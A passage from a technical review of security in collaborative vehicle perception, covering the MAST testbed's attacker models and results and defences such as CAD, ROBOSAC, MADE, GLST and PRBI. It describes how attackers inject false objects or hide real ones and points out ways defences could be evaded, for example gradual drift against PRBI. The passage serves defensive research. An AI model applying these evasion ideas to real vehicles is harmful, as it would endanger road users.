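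Playback slows down when the computer needs more time. This lets MAST handle any number of agents, but it also means a successful run does not show that a real fusion centre could keep up with the traffic.

The fusion centre merges tracks using covariance intersection, and the recordings provide some evidence for that choice. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic, 2026) compares fusion methods without an attacker. The ego vehicle alone reached a mean AP (AP averaged over the object classes) of 0.60. When each roadside sensor used only its own data, treating all reports as independent raised this to 0.86, and covariance intersection raised it to 0.90. When the sensors also frequently passed data to one another, treating reports as independent gave 0.62, and covariance intersection gave 0.86. Double counting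 therefore removed nearly all the benefit of sharing, while covariance intersection preserved most of it. So MAST's attacks target a fusion centre that has no defence but works well without an attacker.

### Inserting an attacker

Normally, an agent's detector publishes its boxes on a topic, and the agent's tracker subscribes to that topic. To attack the agent, MAST makes the detector publish on a different topic when the run starts. An attacker node subscribes to the new topic, changes the list of boxes, and publishes the result on the original topic. The tracker still receives the usual type of message on the usual topic, so neither the detector nor the tracker needs any changes. Hallyburton and colleagues call this dynamic topic remapping.

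The agent runs the same software with and without the attack, so any difference in the results must come from the altered data. Researchers could insert a delay, random noise or a sensor fault in the same way, which would help test whether a defence mistakes ordinary errors for attacks.

MAST also sets the number of agents and attackers when a run starts, whereas ROS2 software usually fixes such settings when the programmer builds it. A script can therefore run the same scene with one, two and three attackers without any changes to the software. The agents announce themselves with status messages, and the broker adds or drops them as they appear and disappear. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that this tests algorithms under more realistic conditions, because many of them work with a fixed set of agents and perfect communication but fail when messages get lost.

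MAST has two attack models:

- **Independent attackers** each control one roadside sensor and change its detections before they reach its tracker. An attacker knows the sensor's position and everything it detects, but nothing about the other attackers. This model stands for laser spoofing, malicious software in the sensor and similar attacks.
- **Coordinated attackers** change an agent's finished tracks on the way to the fusion centre. They send the original tracks to a coordinator node, which combines them, chooses the targets and gives every attacker the same instructions.

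Hallyburton and colleagues suggest that coordinated attackers could work through compromised Wi-Fi hotspots or access points. But signatures would stop someone who controls only an access point from changing tracks, so the results for coordinated attacks apply more directly to insiders who alter the tracks before signing them.

Both models assume that the attack has already succeeded. An independent attacker edits the list of boxes directly, so a run does not show whether a laser or a trojan could have produced the same change. The attackers do not attack the ego vehicle's sensors, which Hallyburton and colleagues assume would be harder to compromise.

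### One run, from scene to score

At the start of an attack, MAST decides how many false objects to add and how many real ones to hide:

$$k_{\text{false}} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda), \qquad k_{\text{hidden}} = r\,|D|$$

Here $\lambda$ is the average number of false objects per draw, $r$ is now the share of real objects to hide, and $|D|$ is the number of objects available as targets. An independent attacker targets the objects its own sensor detects, while the coordinator targets the clusters it forms from all the attackers' tracks. The case studies use $\lambda = 5$ and $r = 20\%$. A Poisson draw with mean 5 gives between 3 and 7 false objects about 74% of the time. If the sensor detects ten real objects, the attacker hides two.

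An independent attacker places its false objects at random within a set distance of its own sensor, and the coordinator places them near any agent in the scene. In each frame, the attacker updates the position of every false object to the current time and adds the object to the agent's list only if it is within that agent's range. Because a false object persists from frame to frame, it can pass the tracker. However, it is not especially likely to be in the ego vehicle's path, because the attacker chose its position at random. To hide real objects, the attacker matches its targets with the objects on the agent's list and deletes the matches.

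The attacked agents pass on their data, the fusion centre merges all the tracks, and the ego vehicle receives the merged list. MAST compares this list with the real objects that are within a set distance of the ego vehicle and visible to at least one agent. It matches objects by overlap and counts the false and missed ones.

The score then makes two comparisons. For the number of false objects $F$, they are

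$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = F_{\text{pool, attacked}} - F_{\text{pool, clean}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ego}} = F_{\text{pool, attacked}} - F_{\text{ego alone}}$$

and the calculation for missed objects is the same. Comparing with the clean pool gives the damage from the attack. Comparing with the ego vehicle alone shows whether the vehicle still gains anything from the pooled list.

In a case study with four roadside sensors, the ego vehicle missed several cars behind other traffic. Without an attack, the pooled list included all of them and added no false objects. Two independent attackers put many false objects on the list, but the real cars stayed on it because other agents still reported them. Two coordinated attackers added fewer false objects but also hid some real ones.

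### Results

Hallyburton and colleagues then repeated the attacks over several scenes with randomly drawn targets, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. The table gives the average changes, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The standard deviation measures how much the results varied, not how precisely the average is known.

| Attackers | False objects, compared with clean pool | False objects, compared with ego alone | Missed objects, compared with clean pool | Missed objects, compared with ego alone |
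|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 independent | +7.92 ± 2.76 | +7.74 | +0.01 ± 0.11 | −7.58 |
| 2 independent | +15.67 ± 5.29 | +15.49 | +0.27 ± 0.47 | −7.32 |
| 3 independent | +23.30 ± 8.19 | +23.12 | +0.33 ± 0.50 | −7.26 |
| 1 coordinated | +3.21 ± 1.47 | +3.04 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −7.60 |
| 2 coordinated | +5.65 ± 2.73 | +5.48 | +0.08 ± 0.28 | −7.51 |
| 3 coordinated | +5.74 ± 2.63 | +5.56 | +0.10 ± 0.29 | −7.50 |

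Subtracting one comparison from the other gives the effect of sharing when nobody is attacking. On average, the clean pool had about 7.6 fewer missed objects and about 0.2 fewer false objects than the ego vehicle alone.

Even three independent attackers reversed only 0.33 of the 7.6 reduction in missed objects, or about 4%. But they also added 23 false objects, so the ego vehicle would have had a more complete list of the real cars, mixed with many that did not exist. Whether it would be better off ignoring the list depends on how it responds to false objects. The precision of the pooled list can't be calculated because the table gives only changes.

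Hallyburton and colleagues also give results for each attacked sensor, but these are nearly the same as the ego vehicle's. With three independent attackers, each attacked sensor has 23 to 24 extra false objects, three times as many as one attacker adds, so these figures must describe the pooled list that the sensor receives, not the list it sends. Without figures for the sent lists, nobody can calculate what share of the attackers' false objects got through the fusion centre.

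### Why inventing objects is easier than hiding them

MAST's fusion centre accepts an object if any agent reports it consistently over time, so a single attacker can add a false car but cannot hide a real one that other agents see.

This is even harder for independent attackers, because each picks its targets at random. If each hides 20% of the objects it detects, two attackers who both see a car will both hide it only 4% of the time, and three will all hide it 0.8% of the time. Coordinated attackers share one list of targets, so they would all hide it 20% of the time. Even then, the car stays on the pooled list if one honest agent detects it.

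The honest agents in these scenes also seem to detect objects very well. On the simulated data, Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic report an AP of 1.00 for roadside LiDAR in all four object classes, compared with 0.65 for a vehicle's LiDAR detecting cars. If MAST's roadside detectors were similarly accurate, a single honest sensor could restore nearly every object the attackers removed. On a real road, that sensor might miss the objects too, so hiding them could be easier than the table suggests.

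This fusion centre accepts false objects because it has no estimate of each agent's field of view, so it cannot treat an agent's failure to report a car as evidence that the car isn't there. Hallyburton and colleagues describe this as the difficulty of distinguishing "natural misses" from "adversarial misses".

A simple remedy would be to accept an object only if two agents report it. This would remove most false objects from independent attackers, who are unlikely to choose the same position, but two coordinated attackers could still report the same false car. The rule would also remove every real object that only one agent can see, including the oncoming car at the T-junction, and so lose some of the 7.6 objects that make sharing worthwhile.

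### Whether coordination makes an attack weaker

In the table, three independent attackers added 23.3 false objects and three coordinated ones added 5.7, but this difference does not by itself show that coordination weakens an attack. Hallyburton and colleagues point out that the settings favour the independent attackers. Each independent attacker makes its own draw of false objects, while coordinated attackers share a single draw, so three independent attackers try to add about three times as many objects. Per draw, the independent attackers added 7.8 objects, against 5.7 for the coordinated ones.

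Coordination also could not help in this test. Its main advantage is that several agents report the same false object, but MAST's fusion centre accepts an object reported by only one agent. Hallyburton and colleagues expect the result to change once the fusion centre has a defence, which should filter out independent false objects more easily than coordinated ones.

The number of draws cannot explain the results with a single attacker, however, because there is one draw in both cases. The independent attacker added 7.9 false objects and the coordinated one added 3.2. The placement of the objects probably explains much of this difference. An independent attacker puts them all around its own sensor. The coordinator may put them near any agent, but a lone attacker can add only those within range of the sensor it controls. This would also explain why the coordinated total rises to 5.7 with a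 second attacker and then hardly changes with a third, since two attackers may already cover nearly all the places that the coordinator chooses.

Placement does not explain why the total levels off at 5.7 instead of 7.9. Another difference is that independent attackers change detections before they reach the agent's tracker, while coordinated attackers change finished tracks. A tracker keeps an object for a few frames after its detections stop, so a false car may stay on the list after it has moved out of the attacker's range. One series of false detections might also produce two tracks. Such extra tracks could explain why there are 7.9 false objects when the draw averages only 5. But Hallyburton and colleagues give $\lambda = 5$ only for the case studies, and the runs behind the table may have used a different value.

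The results for hidden objects also differ from what was expected. Hallyburton and colleagues predicted that coordinated attackers would hide more objects than independent ones, but three coordinated attackers increased missed objects by 0.10, and three independent attackers increased them by 0.33. Choosing targets separately should not have this effect, since independent attackers rarely choose the same car. Some of the missed objects may be a side effect of the false ones. In the paper's sample configuration, the fusion centre groups tracks within a radius of 2.0, presumably in metres. If a random false car lands this close to a real one, it pulls the merged position away from the real car, which counts as missed if the overlap becomes too small. This would happen more often with 23 false objects than with 6. The difference between 0.10 and 0.33 is small compared with the variation between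 results, so it may also be due to chance.

The standard deviations also make it unclear whether the attackers acted independently. If each drew its number of false objects separately, the standard deviation should grow with the square root of the number of attackers, from 2.8 for one to about 4.8 for three. In the table it reaches 8.2, almost three times the value for one attacker. This could happen if all three drew the same number each time, perhaps because they used the same random seed, or if some scenes let more false objects through than others, whoever added them. Separate draws would give the same averages, but the results might vary less between runs.

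To isolate the effect of coordination, an experiment would need to give both groups the same total number of false objects, the same rule for placing them and the same point of entry. It would also need a fusion centre that checks whether agents agree.

### What the runs leave out

Hallyburton and colleagues ran the LiDAR detectors in advance and replayed the resulting boxes. This saves computing time and doesn't affect attacks that edit the boxes. But it means MAST can't test attacks on the point cloud or on feature maps, where the detector's response determines whether the attack works. MAST's results therefore apply only to late fusion, and they give little indication of how often a spoofed sensor would produce a convincing box.

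The ego vehicle is the only moving agent. The roadside sensors stay in known positions, so their tracks are easier to place on a shared map than tracks from several moving cars. In the real recordings of *V2V4Real*, sharing boxes between two cars made detection worse within 30 m even without an attacker. The small reduction in false objects in MAST's clean runs may therefore depend partly on its fixed sensors.

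Hallyburton and colleagues list staying undetected as one of the attacker's goals, but the experiments include no defence at the fusion centre and do not test that goal or measure a false-alarm rate. The table is best used as a baseline for judging defences, which should reduce the number of false objects under attack while keeping as much as possible of the 7.6-object gain from sharing.

The tests also evaluate only the list of objects. They are replay tests, in which the ego vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the list contains. Twenty-three false objects might all be on side streets, and a single one in the ego vehicle's lane could be more dangerous. Hallyburton and colleagues expect errors in the pooled list to cause delays and poor routes, but they do not measure these effects. They present the results mainly as a demonstration of the testbed and leave a more rigorous analysis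 to later work.

### Later additions

The Duke group has since filled several of these gaps. Hallyburton's dissertation, *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (2025), adds a defence that weights each agent's data by the level of trust that the estimator MATE assigns to that agent. In simulated smart-city scenes, the defence significantly reduced the effect of attacks that add, hide or shift objects, and performance stayed high when there was no attack. The MAST runs had not included attacks that shift objects.

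The fusion centre lacks information about what each agent can see. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) addresses this by using a neural network to estimate the visible area from LiDAR data. On replayed CARLA scenes, the complete process ran more than 50 times per second for both a vehicle and an elevated roadside sensor. MAST's sensors record ten times per second, so the estimate would be ready well before the next sweep.

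The group has also extended the software that generates the scenes. Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic describe one sample dataset with four ego vehicles and five roadside stations, which has 300,000 images and 100,000 LiDAR frames from 25 minutes of simulated traffic. The software can also place cameras in the air to imitate drones, although CARLA does not model how drones fly. Researchers can set the random seed and regenerate a scene with, for example, a different sensor height or number of agents. This control would help them compare independent and coordinated attackers more fairly.

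MAST's largest remaining gap is planning and control. Hallyburton and colleagues intended to add them, but the vehicles in the newer datasets still drive with CARLA's built-in autopilot. Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic note that each vehicle's own driving software could control it instead, but they did not try this.

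## Defences that cross-check vehicles against one another

Honest agents looking at the same place at the same time should find the same objects there. A defence can therefore check their reports against one another, which MAST's undefended fusion centre does not do. If a roadside sensor reports a car in a part of the junction that two vehicles can see and find empty, at least one of the three is wrong.

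Cross-checking requires agents with overlapping fields of view, including at least one honest agent that can see the place in question. The defence also needs a reference to treat as correct when agents disagree. A majority vote works only if most of the agents are honest. Most published methods instead compare everything with the ego vehicle's own sensor data, so they can work even if every other agent is malicious. However, they can check only what the ego vehicle itself sees.

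### Maps of free and occupied space

Zhang and colleagues developed Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) to defend against their own attacks. Each vehicle sends its normal data along with a map that marks every part of the road as free, occupied or unknown.

To make this map, a vehicle discards LiDAR points that lie off the road or on the ground and groups the rest into clusters. The outline of each cluster is an occupied area. The vehicle then divides its surroundings into narrow sectors and marks each one as free up to the nearest point that is not on the ground. Everything else is unknown, including the area beyond about 50 m, where the points are too sparse. The vehicle also sends each object's estimated motion so that receivers can correct for the time since the sweep.

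The receiver first looks for contradictions between maps:

$$E = \bigcup_{i,j} \left(O_i \cap F_j\right)$$

where $O_i$ is the area that vehicle $i$ marks as occupied and $F_j$ is the area that vehicle $j$ marks as free. It then merges the maps and treats contradictory areas as unknown, except where its own map covers them, because it trusts its own sensors. Finally, it compares the merged map with the boxes from collaborative perception. A box in free space suggests a false object, and an occupied area without a box suggests a missed one. The receiver ignores very small conflicts, since ordinary errors in timing and position cause many of them.

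An attacker can easily avoid the first check by sending a false map that is consistent with the other vehicles' maps. The comparison with the boxes is harder to avoid, because an attack has to change the ego vehicle's list of objects to do any harm, and an honest vehicle's map can contradict that list. The comparison fails where only the attacker's map covers a place, because the merged map then marks that place as occupied and appears to confirm the false car.

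Zhang and colleagues report that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 3%. It flagged 81 to 84% of the targeted attacks and all of the untargeted attacks by Tu and colleagues. It isn't obvious how the overall figure follows from these rates. For the targeted attacks, the false-alarm rate was 2.0 to 2.7%, except when the attack hid objects in early fusion, where it was 5.6%.

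CAD's false-alarm rates were measured in frames that were under attack, so they are not the share of clean frames in which it raises an alarm. If a rate of 3% applies to each object separately, a frame with 20 correctly detected cars would produce at least one false alarm almost half the time. Most of the false alarms came from boxes that overlapped a real car poorly, so some may have been useful warnings. Small objects are harder for CAD because it judges a conflict by the area of the conflict. It found 78.4% of false pedestrians, but with a false-alarm rate of 14.5%.

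Much of CAD's success comes from the ego vehicle's own map. CAD found 70 to 78% of false objects using that map alone, and 80 to 85% using all the maps. Adding the other vehicles' maps raised the share of missed objects it found from 24–29% to 38–43%. These figures include ordinary detection errors, many of them far away. The attackers' targets were all within 30 m of the ego vehicle, so the other maps would probably help more at a place like the T-junction. In recordings from three real cars at a test site, CAD used another vehicle's map to detect a false car 15 m away in the ego vehicle's blind spot.

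Each map is about 10 KB, so a vehicle that sends ten per second uses 0.8 Mbit/s. The maps are small compared with feature maps, but about three times the size of the box lists in *V2V4Real*. The whole process takes 92 ms on a computer in the vehicle, which only just fits within a LiDAR cycle. CAD also depends on correcting for motion. When Zhang and colleagues delayed half of the frames by 100 ms and kept the false-alarm rate below 5%, CAD found 60% of false objects with the correction and 35% without it.

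A second attacker lowered the detection rate by about 5 percentage points because fewer honest maps remained. CAD also ignores conflicts below a minimum size, so attacks that shift a real car slightly can go undetected. When CAD finds a conflict outside the ego vehicle's view, it can locate the conflict but may not be able to tell which agent caused it. Zhang and colleagues suggest identifying the attacker by majority vote, which requires most of the vehicles to be honest.

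### Searching for a group without an attacker

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROBOSAC, a defence that needs no extra messages. It is designed for intermediate fusion, where the ego vehicle can choose which feature maps to merge. The ego vehicle first detects objects using only its own data. It then merges its feature maps with those of a random group of collaborators and compares the new bounding boxes with the first set. If the two sets are similar enough, it accepts the merged result. Otherwise it tries another group. If no group passes within a set number of tries, it uses only its own data for that frame.

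The number of attempts depends on the share of attackers. If a share $q$ of the collaborators are malicious, a randomly chosen one is honest with probability $1-q$. A group of $s$ is then free of attackers with probability $(1-q)^s$, and $N$ groups in a row all contain an attacker with probability $[1-(1-q)^s]^N$. To find at least one clean group with probability $p$, the ego vehicle needs

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-q)^s\right]} \right\rceil$$

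attempts, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 20% attackers, a group of five is clean with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33, and a 99% chance of success requires 12 attempts. The number rises steeply with the share of attackers. For a group of three, it is 7 attempts at 20% attackers, 19 at 40% and 70 at 60%.

Li and colleagues tested the formula on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, in a scene with five collaborators. The table shows the cases where the ego vehicle tried to find all the honest collaborators.

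| Attackers among five | Honest agents wanted | Attempts allowed by the formula | Frames that succeeded within the limit | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 89% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 86% | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 97% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 21 | 100% | 4.7 |

The success rate should be at least 99% in every row. It falls short because the formula treats each choice as independent, which is inaccurate for a small team. With one attacker among five, only one of the five possible groups of four excludes the attacker, so the chance of picking a clean group is 20%, not the 41% the formula gives. Nine attempts should then succeed 87% of the time, close to the measured 89%.

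On a desktop graphics card, detection took 17 ms with the ego vehicle's data alone and 27 ms for each group. V2X-Sim has five sweeps per second, which leaves time for about seven attempts per frame, while ten sweeps per second would leave time for three. With one attacker among the five and groups of three, three attempts found a clean group in 77% of frames and gave an AP of 74.8 at IoU 0.5, compared with 77.3 for seven attempts. AP was 39.7 without a defence and 63.5 for the ego vehicle alone. A single attempt per frame gave an AP of 69.8, so sharing with this defence was better than not sharing, even though the search did not find a clean group in every frame.

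However, an ego vehicle that always chooses three collaborators loses about 3 points of AP when there is no attacker, because AP was 78.0 with three honest collaborators and 81.3 with all five. If the same agents stay nearby, the vehicle can reduce computation by searching only in the first few frames and remembering the result.

*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) and *CP-uniGuard* (2025) criticise ROBOSAC for needing to know the share of attackers in advance. The criticism is only partly fair, because Li and colleagues include a way to estimate that share. The ego vehicle starts by trusting all the other vehicles and tries smaller groups if that fails. In their tests with attackers present, the estimate took one to three frames on average and was usually right, but it assumed that the share stayed constant.

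CP-Guard replaces random groups with repeated halving. The ego vehicle splits its collaborators into two groups, merges each group's data with its own, and compares the results with its own view. If a group's result agrees, the vehicle accepts all its members; otherwise it splits the group again. It stops when it has found the attackers or enough honest collaborators. (The paper contradicts itself on whether differences above or below the threshold are suspicious, but the method makes sense only if large differences are.) Halving saves checks when attackers are rare. In another team's later tests with five vehicles to check, it took an average of 4.8 checks with 20% attackers and 8 with 80%, whereas checking each vehicle separately would take five.

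Both methods work only if an attack visibly changes what the ego vehicle detects. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a future attack might be dangerous without changing the output much, but knew of none. Pretend Benign, which appeared two years later, evaded ROBOSAC completely on *OPV2V*.

No threshold fully solves this problem. An honest agent that reveals many hidden cars also changes the result a lot, so a strict threshold rejects the agents with the most to contribute. In Li and colleagues' tests, AP stayed between 76.1 and 78.0 across a wide range of thresholds, but the attacks were crude and easy to distinguish from useful new data.

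### Testing each collaborator separately

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the conflict between catching attackers and accepting new objects. The ego vehicle checks one collaborator at a time. It detects objects with and without that agent's feature map, then matches each of its original boxes with one in the new result. The agent scores badly if the original boxes move or lose confidence. Extra boxes aren't penalised, so an honest agent can add cars that the ego vehicle can't see. But a malicious agent can add false cars in the same way, and this comparison won't detect them as long as the original boxes stay in place.

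For a separate test that uses the feature maps, Zhao and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs data, on the changes that honest agents normally cause in the merged map. It reconstructs unusual changes less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. This test could catch a false object in a blind spot if the attack leaves unusual traces in the feature map.

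To decide how large a score is too large, MADE compares it with scores from honest agents:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of honest cases with a score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of honest cases}}$$

If 27 of 2,800 honest cases score at least as high as the agent under test, $\hat{p}$ is 28/2,801, or about 0.01. MADE rejects the agent if either test gives a $\hat{p}$ of at most 0.025, or if both give at most 0.05. These limits should keep the false-alarm rate near 5%.

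The table gives AP in percent at IoU 0.5 for the strongest attack on each dataset. Only DAIR-V2X consists of real recordings. The last row shows a perfect defence that removes only the attacker.

| Defence | V2X-Sim, no attack | V2X-Sim, attack | DAIR-V2X, no attack | DAIR-V2X, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 22.4 | 65.0 | 28.0 |
| ROBOSAC | 59.5 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 42.8 |
| MADE, box test only | 61.9 | 57.8 | 64.9 | 59.0 |
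| MADE, both tests | 61.1 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 59.3 |
| Perfect | 61.8 | 59.8 | 65.0 | 59.4 |

MADE comes close to a perfect defence under attack, but on DAIR-V2X it loses most of the benefit of sharing when there is no attack. That dataset has only two agents, a vehicle and a roadside unit, so a perfect defence under attack would score 59.4, the same as the vehicle alone. Sharing adds 5.5 points when nobody is attacking, and MADE loses 4.4 of them. The target false-alarm rate of 5% could hardly cause such a loss. MADE presumably rejected the honest roadside unit in most frames, and the feature test must be responsible, because the box test alone loses almost nothing. On V2X-Sim, the measured false-alarm rate was 5.5 to 7.6%, much closer to the target. MADE's guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds only if new honest data resemble the data used to set its limits.

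By the same numbers, the feature test hardly seems worthwhile on DAIR-V2X, where it adds 0.3 points under attack. It might be more useful against an attack that adds false objects in blind spots, but Zhao and colleagues used one that mainly suppresses the ego vehicle's existing detections.

MADE doesn't need an honest majority. In a V2X-Sim test where all three collaborators were malicious and acted independently, AP was 48.5, compared with 49.6 for a perfect defence. When one attacker controlled all three and optimised their messages together, AP fell to 44.0. In that case, each message can do too little damage on its own for MADE to detect it, although the combined effect is serious. MADE uses no extra bandwidth, but the amount of computation grows with the number of collaborators because the ego vehicle runs a separate detection for each one.

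### Comparing feature maps directly

Running the detector again for every agent or group takes time. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by examining feature maps before merging them. It aligns each collaborator's map with the ego vehicle's, subtracts one from the other, and gives the difference to a neural network that classifies the sender as honest or malicious. Training pushes the two classes apart, which makes small differences between them easier to recognise.

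Training the classifier requires labelled examples of attacks. Existing datasets had none, so Hu and colleagues generated their own, and the defence depends on those examples. ROBOSAC needs no such training. Li and colleagues compared it with a detector trained to resist one attack. The trained detector reached an AP of 75.6 against that attack but only 43.2 against a different one, while ROBOSAC reached 77.9 and 74.5. A classifier could have a similar weakness, although it might learn signs that many attacks share. Hu and colleagues also warn that a simple classifier would raise many false alarms because feature maps from honest vehicles vary widely from scene to scene.

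According to He and colleagues, LUCIA measures the distance between every pair of feature maps and gives less weight to unusual ones. It doesn't need to run detection repeatedly or exclude any vehicle completely, but several attackers with similar maps can make one another look normal.

For example, suppose five agents share feature maps, and the distance between two maps is 1 for two honest agents, 2 for an honest agent and an attacker, and 0.5 for two attackers. With one attacker, the attacker's average distance from the other agents is 2, and each honest agent's is 1.25. With two attackers, the averages are 1.63 for attackers and 1.5 for honest agents, which are hard to tell apart. With three, they are 1.25 and 1.75, so the defence favours the attackers.

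He and colleagues found this pattern when they tested Pretend Benign on *OPV2V* with Where2comm. The table gives AP at IoU 0.5, which was 0.91 without an attack.

| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

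LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but gave almost no protection against two. ROBOSAC did better against two attackers than against one, perhaps because a single Pretend Benign attacker changes the output too little to exceed ROBOSAC's threshold.

GLST, their own defence, adds three weighted scores for each agent. The first counts for 30%, is similar to LUCIA's, and uses the average distance between complete feature maps. The second counts for 50% and uses the distance to a weighted average of all maps, measured only in selected areas and at several resolutions. The third counts for 20% and measures how closely the pattern in those areas resembles the ego vehicle's. GLST then multiplies each agent's influence on the merged map by its total score. Because the scores are added, one bad result doesn't exclude an honest agent. In a test with two attackers, GLST gave honest agents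 an average score of 0.32 and attackers 0.02, whereas LUCIA gave them 0.68 and 0.62.

GLST adds no messages and requires no repeated detection. But it may be weak in areas the ego vehicle cannot see, where sharing matters most. It selects areas where the ego vehicle is uncertain about an object but its own feature map shows a strong response. A place hidden behind a lorry would probably produce only a weak response, so 70% of the total score would hardly depend on what an agent reports there. An attacker who reports honestly elsewhere might therefore keep a high score while adding a fake car in the blind spot.

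The experiments also don't show that GLST stops colluding attackers, although He and colleagues present this as a main aim. The attackers in the experiments used the same method but computed their messages independently. Attackers who planned together could try to keep all three scores high. He and colleagues don't report how GLST performs without an attack, so it's unclear how much honest data GLST suppresses.

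### Using the previous frame as a reference

All of these defences protect or trust the ego vehicle's own data, so they fail if someone is shining a laser at its LiDAR. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that this data is reliable. Its defence, Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference (PRBI), compares the objects detected in the current frame with those in the last frame it accepted. Traffic changes little in a fraction of a second, so most bounding boxes should still match. Li and colleagues had tried a similar comparison to speed up ROBOSAC, but it slightly reduced accuracy.

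PRBI measures the agreement between two frames as

$$J = \frac{M}{A + B - M}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of boxes in the two frames and $M$ is the number that match. If both frames have ten boxes and nine match, $J$ is 9/11 = 0.82. In Yu and colleagues' simulations, $J$ was around 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 with one. They set the threshold at 0.35.

When $J$ falls below the threshold, PRBI divides all vehicles, including the ego vehicle, into two groups. It merges each group's feature maps separately and compares both results with the reference. If a group passes, every vehicle in it gets a point. Vehicles in a failing group get none, but an honest vehicle can earn points in later frames when it is grouped with different vehicles. An attacker should never earn any, because every group that contains it should fail.

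The results also allow PRBI to estimate the number of attackers. Suppose $k$ of $n$ vehicles are malicious. There are $2^n-1$ ways to choose a group of at least one vehicle, and $2^{n-k}-1$ of these groups contain no attacker. The chance that a random group is clean is therefore

$$\frac{2^{n-k}-1}{2^n-1} \approx 2^{-k}$$

If $\eta$ is the observed share of successful checks, setting it equal to $2^{-k}$ gives

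$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{\eta}$$

For five vehicles with two attackers, the exact chance is 7/31 = 0.226 and the approximation is 0.25. Yu and colleagues split the vehicles at random and measured $\eta$ = 0.258 after 29 frames, which gives an estimate of $k$ = 1.95. The approximation is less accurate when few vehicles are honest. With four attackers, they measured $\eta$ = 0.045, which gives an estimate of $k$ = 4.5.

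The full method puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group instead of splitting the vehicles at random. The size of that group is the current estimate of $k$, rounded down. If the estimate is too low, at least one attacker remains in the other group, both groups fail, and $\eta$ falls, which raises the estimate. If the estimate is high enough and PRBI has ranked the vehicles correctly, the other group passes and the estimate falls. The estimate therefore still settles near the true number of attackers. PRBI uses Bayes' rule to combine each vehicle's recent and long-term record into a probability that it is honest, and excludes the least trustworthy vehicles once the estimate is stable.

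PRBI needs two checks in most frames. When an attack begins and both groups contain attackers, it needs more, because it keeps splitting the groups until it finds a clean one. It averaged 2.5 checks per frame with five vehicles, compared with 6.7 for CP-Guard's halving method and 7.1 for ROBOSAC. The ROBOSAC figure comes from the cases in the table above, where the ego vehicle looks for every honest agent. With a single attacker among five, ROBOSAC averaged 1.3 attempts to find just one honest collaborator. PRBI sends no extra data.

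With five vehicles, PRBI identified the attackers within about two to four frames on average. When 40% of the vehicles were attackers, it also wrongly excluded 6% of honest vehicles. With 15 vehicles, its estimate needed about 100 frames to settle (20 seconds at V2X-Sim's five frames per second), and with 20 vehicles it needed up to 500 (100 seconds). While the estimate settles, PRBI can exclude suspicious vehicles but has to keep running the checks.

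PRBI's results show that it recovers between 79.4% and 86.9% of the precision lost to an attack. The abstract wrongly describes these figures as percentages of the precision before the attack. In one test with two attackers among five vehicles, AP at IoU 0.5 fell from 80.7 to 17.0, and PRBI raised it to 68.9. This recovered 81% of the loss and brought AP to 85% of its original level. The ego vehicle alone reached 56.4, so sharing with PRBI was still worthwhile under attack.

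The low threshold makes PRBI suitable mainly for detecting attacks that disrupt the whole scene. If the previous frame has ten boxes and all ten still match, an attacker can add 18 false ones before $J$ falls below 0.35. Adding one car to the ego vehicle's path reduces $J$ only to 0.91. Yu and colleagues argue that missing an attack that leaves $J$ high is acceptable because it has not significantly affected perception. This does not hold for targeted attacks, where one false or missing car can cause a collision. An honest participant can also trigger the checks when it joins. If a roadside unit comes into range and raises the number of objects from 10 to 30, $J$ drops to 0.33.

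PRBI also assumes that the first frame is correct. If an attack is already under way, the false objects become part of the reference. As long as the attacker keeps them consistent from frame to frame, $J$ stays high and PRBI never starts its checks. If the attack then stops or changes abruptly, data from honest vehicles may disagree with the reference. An attacker could also start after a clean first frame and change the scene gradually, because each accepted frame can become the reference for the next.

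Yu and colleagues tested attacks that occurred every one, three or five frames. PRBI found all the attackers, but it always had a clean reference. On a real road, vehicles join and leave constantly, and the ego vehicle may meet an attacker before it has any trustworthy shared frame. The ego vehicle could use its own sensors for the first frame, but PRBI would then depend again on that vehicle being honest.

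## Defences that estimate how far to trust each vehicle

Most of the cross-checking defences either accept or reject an agent's data. This works well against an agent that sends false data in every message, but honest agents also contradict one another when they miss objects, detect things that aren't there, or lose accuracy because of a dirty lens. In *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, a study of drones that share camera detections, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) argue that these errors can look like attacks or hide them, so rules that eliminate any inconsistent agent don't work well for real sensors. The alternative is to keep a running estimate of each agent's trustworthiness and adjust its influence to match. An agent then loses a little influence after one contradiction and most of it if the contradictions continue.

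### Why the tracker's own score fails

Trackers already accumulate evidence over time. Many keep a track score, the logarithm of how much more likely the detections are if the object is real than if it is false. Each detection raises the score, each miss lowers it, and the tracker confirms the object when the score passes a threshold. Hallyburton and Pajic (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Trust in Collaborative Multi-Agent Autonomy*, calculated how this score behaves when $K_a$ attackers report a false object and $K_b$ honest agents see nothing there. The change per frame is at most

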